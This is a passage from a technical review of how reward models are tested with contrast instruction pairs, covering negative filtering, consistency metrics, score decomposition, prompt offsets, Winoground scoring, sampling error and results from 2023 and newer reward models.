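To filter negatives, some developers skip the closest matches. One team compared passages ranked 0 to 100, 30 to 100 and 50 to 100, and found that starting at 30 helped to remove false negatives. Others discard every negative above a fixed similarity, as the upper limit of the band does, and one team tested cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Moreira and colleagues criticise skipping by rank because it doesn't account for how similar the passages are, and a fixed cutoff because it doesn't account for how similar the query is to its own positive.

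They instead set the cutoff separately for each query, and a limit of 95% of the positive's similarity worked best in their tests. If a query has a similarity of 0.8 to its positive, negatives must stay below 0.76. If the similarity is only 0.6, negatives must stay below 0.57, whereas a fixed cutoff of 0.7 would have let in passages that seem more relevant than the known answer. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which presents a family of models for searching images of document pages, uses the same 95% limit. Thakur and colleagues object that even this rule does not account for differences between individual examples, so they have a language model read the passages.

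*Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) gives some support to the idea of a middle range. It reports that models trained only on hard negatives did no better than models trained on random ones, and that the developers came to rely on "semi-hard" negatives instead. However, this result is about training, and a pair that is too hard to be useful in training may still be a good test item if its label is right.

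### A proposal for a sounder procedure

The evidence from retrieval suggests some changes to the way contrast pairs are chosen. What follows is a proposal and not an established method.

A researcher would first remove the fixed request from each prompt and embed only the text that varies, then set the lower similarity limit as a percentile. A dataset of 5,000 prompts contains about 12.5 million possible pairs, and the researcher might consider only the most similar 0.1%, or about 12,500. This rule would select the same pairs with any encoder that ranks them in the same order, even if the similarity scores were different. Because some encoders would rank the pairs differently, it would be worth repeating the test with a second one.

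A percentile is less suitable for the upper limit, because one dataset may contain many duplicate questions and another none. The researcher could instead use known positives, made by having people or a language model reword a few hundred prompts without changing their meaning. The encoder would compare each prompt with its rewording, and the upper limit would be the similarity that, say, 95% of these pairs exceed. If this limit were below the lower limit, the encoder could not tell a reworded prompt from a similar one, and the researcher would need a better encoder.

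A similarity limit ignores the responses, so a judge must also read them. For each pair, the judge would decide whether y_B is an acceptable answer to x_A and whether y_A is an acceptable answer to x_B. The pair would stay in the test only if neither was acceptable. This is stricter than Shen and colleagues' quality check, in which judges only had to choose the better match. Thakur and colleagues' two-stage method would keep the cost down by having a cheap model read everything and a stronger one reread the doubtful cases. People would need to check a sample, since an overcautious judge might throw out the subtlest pairs, which are the most valuable.

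The researcher would then divide the pairs into several bins by similarity. For each bin, the report would give the number of pairs, the share the judge rejected, and the accuracy of a word counter and of the reward model. Each bin needs enough pairs to keep the standard error small. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for a scorer that guesses.

Suppose a reward model scored 75% in the least similar bin and 55% in the most similar. Without the filter, this drop could mean either that the model relies on topic, which helps less as the prompts become more alike, or that the closest pairs have more arbitrary labels. If the drop remained after the filter had removed the interchangeable answers, arbitrary labels would be a much less likely cause. The drop would not show in a single average over the whole band, which would be 65% if the bins were equally large.

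## Scoring a pair: what each comparison measures and what chance means

A test item with two prompts and two responses gives a reward model four combinations to score. Shen and colleagues compare these scores in two ways. Let N be the number of items, and let 1[ ] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

response consistency = (1/N) × sum over items of 1[ r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B) ],

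instruction consistency = (1/N) × sum over items of 1[ r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A) ].

Both formulas compare the score of y_A under x_A with a second score. The first formula replaces the response with y_B, and the second replaces the prompt with x_B. Each item also allows another comparison of each kind, starting from y_B under x_B, which the formulas don't use.

Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores to the RAM and ROM questions:

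| | y_A: "Random Access Memory" | y_B: "Read-Only Memory" |
|---|---|---|
| x_A: what does RAM stand for? | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| x_B: what does ROM stand for? | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The response comparisons run along the rows. The model gets both right, since the correct answer scores higher for the RAM question (2.0 to 1.0) and for the ROM question (2.6 to 2.4). The instruction comparisons run down the columns, and the model gets only one right. "Read-Only Memory" correctly scores higher under its own question (2.6) than under the RAM question (1.0), but "Random Access Memory" scores lower under its own question (2.0) than under the ROM question (2.4). By the two formulas, this item counts as a success for response consistency and a failure for instruction consistency. If the ROM question had been prompt A, the item would have counted as a success for both.

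### Splitting a score into four parts

The model in the example picks the right answer to both questions. It fails one instruction comparison because it gives higher scores to everything under the ROM question. To separate this effect from the others, one can write each score as a sum of four parts:

r(x, y) = m + p(x) + q(y) + f(x, y).

The constant m is the average of the four scores, here 2.0. The prompt offset p(x) is a row's average minus m. The rows average 1.5 and 2.5, so the offset is −0.5 for the RAM question and +0.5 for the ROM question. The response part q(y) is a column's average minus m. The columns average 2.2 and 1.8, so it is +0.2 for the RAM answer and −0.2 for the ROM answer. The fit part f(x, y) is what remains of each score after subtracting the other three parts. It is +0.3 for the two matched combinations and −0.3 for the two mismatched ones. For the RAM question with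 its own answer, the parts add up to the original score, 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.0.

A response comparison subtracts two scores with the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels:

r(x_A, y_A) − r(x_A, y_B) = [q(y_A) − q(y_B)] + [f(x_A, y_A) − f(x_A, y_B)] = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

For the ROM question, the response difference counts the other way, and the margin is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. An instruction comparison subtracts two scores with the same response, so the response part cancels:

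r(x_A, y_A) − r(x_B, y_A) = [p(x_A) − p(x_B)] + [f(x_A, y_A) − f(x_B, y_A)] = −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4.

For "Read-Only Memory" the margin is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. Response consistency therefore reflects both fit and a general tendency to score one of the responses higher, and instruction consistency reflects both fit and a general tendency to score one of the prompts higher.

Adding the two matched scores and subtracting the two mismatched ones removes both kinds of interference:

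D = r(x_A, y_A) + r(x_B, y_B) − r(x_A, y_B) − r(x_B, y_A).

In the example, D = 2.0 + 2.6 − 1.0 − 2.4 = 1.2. This is the sum of the two response margins (1.0 + 0.2) and also of the two instruction margins (−0.4 + 1.6), so if D is positive, the model gets at least one comparison of each kind right. It gets both response comparisons right only if half of D is larger than the difference between the response parts, and both instruction comparisons right only if half of D is larger than the difference between the prompt offsets. Here half of D is 0.6 and those differences are 0.4 and 1.0, so the model gets both response comparisons right but only one instruction comparison.

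A model can have a positive D without understanding the questions, because the fit part includes anything that depends on the combination of prompt and response, such as shared words. The word counter applied earlier to Shen and colleagues' four printed examples has a positive D on all of them, even though it gets one response comparison wrong and ties another.

The sign of D can also depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose the matched scores are 1 and 5, and the mismatched scores are 0 under the first prompt and 5.5 under the second. D is then 0.5. Squaring the scores keeps their order but changes D to −4.25. The sign of D cannot change this way when both response comparisons are right, because any order-preserving transformation keeps both margins positive. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the raw scores are the natural scale, because the difference between two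 scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one response to the other.

### Why training does not fix the prompt offset

Shen and colleagues expected reward models to do worse on instruction consistency, because training teaches them to rank responses and never to rank prompts. The problem goes deeper than a lack of practice. Take any reward model r and any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and define a new model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For every training pair,

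r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The ranking loss depends only on this gap, so both models have the same loss. They also have the same ordinary preference accuracy and response consistency, and the same D on every pair, but their instruction consistency can differ. Adding 1 to both scores for the RAM question turns the first row of the table into 3.0 and 2.0, and the model then gets all four comparisons right. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives the general rule that the shift changes a comparison between prompts x and x′ by c(x) − c(x′), which the ranking loss does not determine.

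In *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper on training language models from preferences without a separate reward model, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They show that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, and trace this to a well-known lack of constraints in the Plackett-Luce family, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings of several items. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the same result as a proposition.

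Rafailov and colleagues also show that equivalent reward functions lead to the same chatbot, at least in theory. When training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, the best possible language model gives each response the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so nothing changes. For example, suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either answer to the RAM question, no other answers are possible, and β is 1. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the trained model gives the right answer with a probability of about 0.73. With scores of 102 and 101, the probability is the same.

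In practice, training only approximates this optimum, and the offset can make it harder to reach. Rafailov and colleagues note that without a suitable correction for each prompt, the estimates that guide each training step can vary a lot, which makes learning unstable. Developers therefore often subtract a baseline from the rewards, such as the score of a human-written response to the same prompt.

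A model can therefore rank responses perfectly and still have an instruction consistency of about 50%. Suppose we take a perfect ranker and, for each prompt, add one large random number to all its scores. In every pair, both responses will then score higher under the prompt with the larger number, which is right for one response and wrong for the other. So low instruction consistency does not prove that a reward model is defective if its only job is to rank responses to the same prompt.

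The one exception is when a model gets both instruction comparisons wrong on the same pair. D must then be negative, so at least one response comparison is wrong too. No prompt offset can make both instruction comparisons right in this case, because D does not contain the offset. If D is positive, some offset always makes both right. Telling these cases apart requires all four scores, but the instruction consistency formula uses only two.

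A trained network computes all its scores with the same weights, so its offsets for different prompts can't be set independently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn that the algebra does not predict how a trained model will respond to a mismatched prompt. They tested whether a response scored higher under its own prompt than under three related prompts that asked for something else, so chance is 25%. As a control, they replaced the response with a fixed, generic reply thanking the user for the question. Five reward models then gave the reply its highest score under the original prompt about as often as chance would predict, but two others did so 43% and 47% of the time. With the real responses these figures were 94% to 97%, so the prompt offset accounted for part of the two models' success. The same control would be easy to add to a contrast set by scoring x_A and x_B with one neutral reply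 and checking whether the difference predicts the instruction failures.

### When developers compare scores across prompts

The prompt offset matters when someone compares scores from different prompts. Suppose a developer wants to keep good training examples and discards everything that scores below 2.2. In the table, the model ranks the two answers to each question correctly, but this rule would keep both answers to the ROM question, including the wrong one, and discard both answers to the RAM question, including the right one.

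Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied this use with 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models scored all 1,512 responses, and the researchers kept the top 30% for each model. The kept responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then removed most of the prompt offset by subtracting each prompt's average score on twelve other responses written by two language models. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

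The offsets therefore contained useful information about which prompts had better responses. This is somewhat surprising for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, because their loss does not constrain the offset, yet two of them had the largest drops. But the offsets reflected more than quality. In a later version of the dataset, human ratings hardly differed between prompts on average, while differences between prompts accounted for about a third to two thirds of the variation in the models' scores.

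Developers can fix the offset during training by using ratings instead of preferences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the term improved the rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points but lowered accuracy within prompts from 76.1% to 75.3%. A developer who chose between the two models by ordinary preference accuracy would therefore have picked the worse one for this task. It is less clear that better selection leads to a better chatbot, because in a preliminary experiment, language models trained on responses selected with and without the offset performed about equally well.

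Another option is to collect preferences between responses to different prompts. If an annotator judges whether y_A is a better answer to x_A than y_B is to x_B, the gap in the loss contains c(x_A) − c(x_B), so the offsets can no longer vary independently. If the comparisons connect all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain undetermined.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. They expect comparisons across prompts to give more accurate labels, because two random answers to one question are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is small. In their experiments with two datasets and six language models, reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons across prompts were better at picking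 the best of 500 responses than those trained on the same number of same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was greatest when the responses to a prompt were similar in quality and shrank when they were very different.

These results support cross-prompt training, but they are not direct evidence about the offset, because picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt does not involve it. Sun and colleagues also used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. If that model was trained in the ordinary way, its training did not fix its offsets, yet its labels depended on them. People may also find it hard to say whether a recipe is a better answer to one question than a proof is to another.

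### What guessing and shortcuts would score

Three hypothetical scorers show how particular faults affect the metrics. The first scorer's output depends only on the response, the second's depends only on the prompt, and the third's is random for every combination. A fourth, included for comparison, ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly but adds a large random offset to all of that prompt's scores. The table gives the percentage of pairs each scorer would get right, counting ties as wrong, as in Shen and colleagues' formulas. It assumes that no two prompts or responses get the same score by accident, and that one prompt in each pair is labeled A at random.

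| Scorer | One response comparison | One instruction comparison | Both response comparisons | Both instruction comparisons | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt only | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Perfect ranker, large random offsets | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The response-only scorer ranks the two responses in the same order under both prompts. It is therefore right under one prompt and wrong under the other in every pair, which gives it a response consistency of 50%. The random scorer also gets 50%, so this metric cannot distinguish a scorer with a fixed preference from one that guesses. If both response comparisons must be right, the response-only scorer gets 0% and the random scorer gets 25%. Gardner and colleagues used the same all-or-nothing rule for their contrast sets.

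The random scorer gets both response comparisons right a quarter of the time, because each has a 1/2 chance of being right and the two are independent, since they have no scores in common. All four comparisons are right exactly when the two matched combinations have the two highest scores. Six different pairs could have the two highest scores, and each is equally likely, so the probability is 1/6. It would be 1/16 if the four comparisons were independent, but they share the same four scores.

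The average over single comparisons only loosely limits the stricter score. A model that is right in 55% of response comparisons may get both right on anywhere from 10% to 55% of pairs. If its errors were spread at random, the figure would be about 30%. A lower figure would suggest a fixed favourite, as it did for the parser in Johnson and Marasović's reanalysis.

The response-only scorer has an instruction consistency of 0% only because its score never changes with the prompt, which makes every instruction comparison a tie. A real model that nearly ignores the prompt would still give a response slightly different scores under different prompts. If the direction of these differences were random, its instruction consistency would be 50%, even though the model would be almost the same as the response-only scorer. The size of the margins is therefore worth reporting too, for example by dividing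 D by the standard deviation of the model's scores.

### The same scores in Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a well-known test of models that match images with text, already uses this stricter scoring. Experts assembled its 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, so a model cannot match them to the images by vocabulary. In one item, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the second describes a shopping cart in a tree.

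If the image stands for the prompt and the caption for the response, the text score is the share of items in which a model gets both response comparisons right by choosing the right caption for each image. The image score is the share in which it gets both instruction comparisons right by choosing the right image for each caption. The group score is the share in which it gets all four right. Thrush and colleagues scored the items as sets because earlier work on a similar language test had found that scoring the two halves separately tends to overestimate a model's ability. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) swaps the names "text score" and "image score", so it helps to check the definitions when comparing papers.

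The table gives some of the results as percentages. The last row comes from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), which tested newer models.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
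| SigLIP 2 Giant | 38.75 | 17.00 | 13.25 |

All of these models have image and group scores below chance. Random errors would not produce this pattern consistently, but a strong preference for one image would. In the four-part split, when the image offsets differ greatly, one image wins for both captions, so the model gets exactly one of the two comparisons right and receives no credit. Thrush and colleagues give a similar explanation for items whose images come from the same photo series. On these, 12 of the 19 models they tested had a group score of 0%, which they take as a sign that the models always chose one image whatever the caption, or one caption whatever the image. This category has only 23 items, but a random scorer would fail on all of them only about 1.5% of the time.

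The human figures are a fair comparison because people did the same task as the models. Each annotator saw one image and one caption and judged whether they matched, and the score was the share of "yes" answers.

### Ties and sampling error

This way of scoring people also produced ties. One Winoground pair shows a child looking at someone through a magnifying glass in one image and only holding it in the other. All ten annotators accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images, because the child has the glass in each. The two scores were therefore equal, which the strict rule counted as an error.

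Reward models that output a decimal number rarely produce exact ties, although rounding can cause some. A common 16-bit number format has steps of 1/64 between 2 and 4, so two scores in that range that differ by less than 1/64 may come out the same. Ties are much more common when a chatbot judge gives whole-number ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per response from each of two Claude models and still found ties in 27% and 36% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. If 36% of pairs tie and the judge chooses randomly on the rest, strict scoring, which counts ties as wrong, has a chance baseline of 32% rather than 50%.

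Some researchers, including Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give half credit for a tie when they define accuracy. This brings the baseline back to 50%, but it also makes a model that ignores the prompt look the same as one that guesses, since both would score 50% on instruction consistency. Reporting the share of ties separately avoids this problem.

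A result can differ from even the right baseline by luck. If a scorer is right with probability p on each of N independent pairs, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). A result of 55% is one standard error above a 50% baseline with 100 pairs, two with 400 and just over three with 1,000. Human accuracy is also subject to this error. Shen and colleagues' three judges chose the right response for 81% of the StackExchange items. If they judged 100 items from that dataset, the standard error is 3.9 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 73% to 89%.

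The standard error should be calculated over pairs, not comparisons, because the two comparisons in a pair can depend on each other. With 400 pairs and both response comparisons averaged, a random scorer's result has a standard error of about 1.8 points, whereas a response-only scorer gets exactly 50% every time. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent either, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculate their intervals by repeatedly resampling prompts.

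The stricter score can reveal a fixed preference with very little data. A response-only scorer never gets both response comparisons in a pair right. A random scorer has about a 0.3% chance of going 20 pairs without getting both right in any of them.

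## The 2023 results: near-chance scores from models with good ordinary accuracy

Reward models from 2023 scored near chance on contrast instructions, even though they were fairly accurate on ordinary preference pairs. In the main experiment by Shen and colleagues, the models averaged 75.6% on ordinary preference accuracy, 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency. The three authors who judged the pairs without tools scored 82.8% and 81.7% on the two consistency metrics.

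### Training and results

The reward models started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta had released earlier that year. Shen and colleagues trained one reward model each on WMT, Twitter and RealSumm. For StackExchange they used the public reward model from StackLLaMA, an earlier demonstration of RLHF on StackExchange questions. They also trained a reward model on a mixture of all four datasets. To save computing power, they trained low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust a language model while its original weights stay fixed.

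The table gives the results as percentages. "Separate" means one model per dataset, and "mixed" means the model trained on all four.

| Metric | Scorer | StackExchange | WMT | Twitter | RealSumm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Separate | 67.3 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary accuracy | Mixed | 67.1 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| Response consistency | Separate | 50.1 | 56.4 | 60.1 | 47.7 | 53.6 |
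| Response consistency | Mixed | 49.7 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| Response consistency | People without tools | 81.0 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| Instruction consistency | Separate | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Instruction consistency | Mixed | 48.0 | 48.1 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 48.8 |
| Instruction consistency | People without tools | 82.1 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 |

Mixed training made little difference. Shen and colleagues suggest that the four tasks have too little in common for training on one to help with another. The mixture also still contains no comparisons between responses to different prompts.

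Shen and colleagues do not report the number of pairs, but the scores imply a minimum. If the 50.1% on StackExchange comes from a single run, there were at least 335 pairs, because with fewer pairs no whole number of correct answers rounds to 50.1%. With 335 independent pairs, a 95% interval would run from about 45% to 55%, far below the human score. By the same reasoning, the 60.1% on Twitter requires at least 138 pairs. With 138 pairs, that score would be 2.4 standard errors above chance, so the Twitter model probably made some use of the prompt.

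The human figures are a slightly generous baseline. The abstract compares the reward models with "average humans", but the judges were researchers who knew how the pairs had been made, and the score is for their majority vote on 100 items. If each judge is independently right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a majority score of 82.8% implies about 74% for a single judge. Judges tend to get the same items wrong, so the real figure is probably between 74% and 83%. Even 74% is 20 points above the reward models' response consistency.

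The figures for individual datasets are also somewhat doubtful. In a separate experiment in the appendix, LLaMA-7B has an ordinary accuracy of 70.9% on WMT and 79.8% on RealSumm, almost the reverse of the 78.0% and 72.1% in the main results. Someone may have swapped two columns. The averages in the two experiments hardly differ.

### Four base models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three older and smaller language models. The table gives averages over the four datasets, in per cent.

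| Base model | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 72.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 73.5 | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 74.1 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |

Ordinary accuracy rises steadily from the smallest model to the largest, though only by about three points. Response consistency rises by less than two points and instruction consistency falls by about as much.

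Some differences between the models don't show in the averages. LLaMA's response consistency is 60.1% on Twitter, compared with 52.4% to 53.5% for the other three models, and 56.4% on WMT, compared with 50.6% to 51.6%. On RealSumm, though, it is about five points below all three. The better base model may have helped with short texts, but it is hard to be sure without knowing the number of pairs.

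The source table may contain a mistake. On StackExchange, GPT-Neo and GPT-J have the same instruction consistency, 50.9%, and their scores also match to the first decimal under each of the three remedies that Shen and colleagues tried. Two different models are unlikely to match four times by chance.

Good ordinary accuracy did not require a large model. For an experiment on tampering with training data, Shen and colleagues also trained a reward model from the smallest GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion parameters. It averaged 70.2%, compared with 75.3% for LLaMA-7B in the same experiment. A model that small understands little about programming questions or German, so many of the preference pairs can probably be decided from surface features of the responses.

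### What a response consistency of 53.6% can mean

The prompt offset cancels in a response comparison, so it cannot explain the low response consistency. Interchangeable answers cannot explain it either, since the quality check suggests they lower the ceiling by only a few points.

A response-only shortcut would explain the near-chance score, since it scores 50%. A model could reach 53.6% if it used the prompt correctly in 7.2% of pairs and ignored it in the rest, because 7.2% + 92.8%/2 = 53.6%.

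Weak, noisy use of the prompt would explain a near-chance score just as well. The model might respond to the prompt in every pair, but so weakly that other differences between the two responses nearly always decide the result. If the fit between prompt and response adds the same amount to every margin, and the other differences are normally distributed around zero, a score of 53.6% means the fit is worth about 0.09 standard deviations of those differences. On Twitter it would be worth about 0.26, and matching the human judges' accuracy would require about 0.95.

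Some of the noise could also vary from prompt to prompt, so that the model doesn't consistently score the same response higher. A model whose errors were independent would get both response comparisons right in about 29% of pairs (0.536 squared). A model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt in 93% of pairs would get both right in only about 7%. Shen and colleagues score one response comparison per pair, so their results don't distinguish these cases, but anyone who still has the scores could do so in minutes.

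A model could solve the printed RealSumm example, about Staten Island and Devon, just by matching names, yet the LLaMA model trained on RealSumm scored 47.7%. If the example is at all typical, the scores this model gave to summaries did not depend on whether they were about the people in the article.

### What an instruction consistency of 49.4% can mean

The instruction consistency figures support the weaker conclusion that, when the prompt changed, whether the score rose or fell was unrelated to how well the response fit the prompt. Shen and colleagues report no margins, so we can't tell how much the score moved.

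Shen and colleagues expected instruction consistency to be lower than response consistency, and on average it was for all four base models. But with GPT-2 the difference was only 0.7 points, and on RealSumm the separately trained LLaMA model scored higher on instruction consistency (52.6%) than on response consistency (47.7%).

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) takes prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute and scores each response under both versions with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. Responses written for the "white" version scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" one. Responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, by 0.153. Half the difference between these two gaps, about 0.09, is the bonus a response gets for being scored under the prompt it was written for. The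 average of the gaps, about 0.24, is the difference between the prompt offsets.

If every response behaved like the average, instruction consistency on these prompts would be exactly 50%, because the "white" version would always win. The scores would still show that the reward model is sensitive to fit. The same arithmetic applies to contrast sets, although these are not contrast pairs, because in many cases the right answer should not depend on the attribute. Reporting the bonus and the offset for a contrast set would take only a few lines of code.

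### Was over-optimisation to blame?

Shen and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to "over-optimization towards the training distribution". Here the phrase must mean that the reward model itself has learned its training data too closely. In RLHF, over-optimisation usually means training a chatbot so hard against a reward model that its scores keep rising while its answers get worse, but this test involves no chatbot.

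The experiment does not show that the models memorised particular prompts. The contrast pairs come from prompts that the models never saw in training, except perhaps on StackExchange, where StackLLaMA's developers had chosen the training data. The ordinary accuracy of 75.6% also comes from held-out test data, so what the models learned did carry over to new prompts. Training stopped when performance on the development data was best, a standard guard against memorisation. Shen and colleagues do not report accuracy on the training data, so the size of the gap between training and test accuracy is unknown.

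The models could still have learned patterns that hold throughout a dataset. If raters tend to prefer the more fluent paraphrase, a preference for fluency will help predict their choices in both the training and test data. It fails only when both responses are fluent, as they usually are in a contrast pair. Later in the paper, Shen and colleagues come close to this explanation when they suggest that the standard way of training reward models may be the cause.

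### Unfamiliar comparisons

One could object that the test is unfair because it requires a comparison the models never had to make in training. All the candidate summaries of the Staten Island article are about the same woman, so her name never helps to tell a preferred summary from a rejected one. Likewise, all the candidate translations of a German sentence are attempts to translate that same sentence. A model's scores for swapped responses are therefore largely a by-product of other things it has learned.

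The objection helps explain the result, but the failure still matters because developers need to know how a reward model scores responses unlike those in its training data, which reinforcement learning will keep producing. How much it matters depends on the pair. No competent chatbot would summarise an article about Devon when asked about one from New York, so a reward model may never need to penalise that. But a chatbot might well explain ROM when asked about RAM, or leave the tsunami out of a translation. An average over both kinds of pair cannot show how the models handle the realistic mistakes.

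Other features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. The four base models came out between 2019 and 2023, have at most 7 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions before the reward training. Shen and colleagues used low-rank adapters and did not test whether full training would do better. GPT-4's scores of about 96% don't show what a reward model could achieve, because GPT-4 saw both candidates at once.

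### Evidence from newer reward models

No one appears to have published a rerun of this benchmark on reward models from 2025 or 2026. *It Takes Two* (2024) builds pairs in the same way, with a band of 0.8 to 0.9, but uses them to study how well a reward model and a chatbot work together. Other tests change the prompt in other ways. For example, *RMGAP* (2026) writes a separate prompt for each of four responses in different styles, and *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) shuffles mathematics questions among their solutions.

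The closest evidence on current models comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who scored responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, under their own prompts and under wrong ones. The wrong prompts included randomly chosen ones and related ones, which a language model wrote to ask for something else on a similar subject. The first results column in the table shows the percentage of responses that scored higher under their own prompt than under all four random prompts; guessing would give 20%. The other two columns show how far the average score fell under a wrong prompt, in standard deviations of the model's normal scores.

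| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random ones (%) | Fall under random prompts | Fall under related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 99 | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99 | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 94 | 3.37 | 1.77 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 99 | 2.77 | 1.75 |

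These models clearly use the prompt. In the control with a generic reply, the original prompt beat the random ones only 19% to 21% of the time, so prompt offsets do not explain the result. A statistical breakdown found that the match between a response and its own prompt affected scores 4 to 18 times as much as the choice of response did. For the 2023 LLaMA models, differences between responses seem to have mattered far more than the match.

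Random prompts are an easy test, like the egg and passport example, because a model could pass by recognising the topic. Related prompts are harder. Scores fell less with them than with random prompts for six of the seven models, and by almost the same amount for Tulu-3. But the related prompts' similarity to the originals was not kept within a set range, and a single changed word, as in the RAM and ROM questions, may be much harder to notice than a different request. High scores here therefore do not guarantee high scores on contrast instructions.

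These findings make it harder to attribute the 2023 results to model size or the ranking loss alone. The smallest model in the table has less than half as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models from Qwen3-1.7B, a recent small language model, using the Bradley-Terry loss and only 6,667 preference pairs. These models' scores still fell by about 2.0 standard deviations under random prompts. They differ from Shen and colleagues' models in several ways, including a newer base model, more varied prompts and full training instead of adapters, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

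The input format may also matter. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the end-of-text marker, the fall in scores under random prompts shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five models that use one, which removed much of these models' apparent sensitivity to the prompt. Shen and colleagues say only that they joined the prompt and the response. Their models' ordinary accuracy makes a gross formatting error unlikely, but anyone rerunning the test should first confirm that each model receives its input in the format it was trained on.

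## Response shortcuts and memorised prompt patterns: evidence from other tests

A reward model that takes the prompt into account can still fail a contrast pair, because its scores may depend on the general kind of prompt but not on the detail that changes the right answer. Suppose the training data contained a question about RAM, and people preferred the answer "Random Access Memory". The table gives invented scores for that answer under three questions.

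| Reward model | What does RAM stand for? | What does ROM stand for? | How long should I boil an egg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fluency alone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Learned a pattern for similar questions | 2.0 | 1.9 | −1.5 |
| Scores the fit with the question | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The fluency scorer uses a response-only shortcut. The model in the middle row has memorised a prompt pattern. It learned to give this answer a high score for questions of a certain form, and it still does so for a near-duplicate question that needs a different answer. Both models give the wrong answer a high score under the ROM question, so a contrast set doesn't distinguish them. Scoring the answer under an unrelated prompt does, because only the fluency scorer's output stays the same.

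Response shortcuts and memorised prompt patterns also need different remedies. Removing near-duplicate prompts from the training data might weaken memorised patterns, but it would not stop a model from rewarding fluency.

### Deleting most of the conversation

To look for the shortcut, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each prompt in this dataset is the whole conversation up to the response. Dou and colleagues deleted more and more text from the start of each held-out conversation and measured ordinary preference accuracy with what was left.

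| Share of the prompt deleted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 71.9 | 21.9 |
| 90 | 68.5 | 18.5 |
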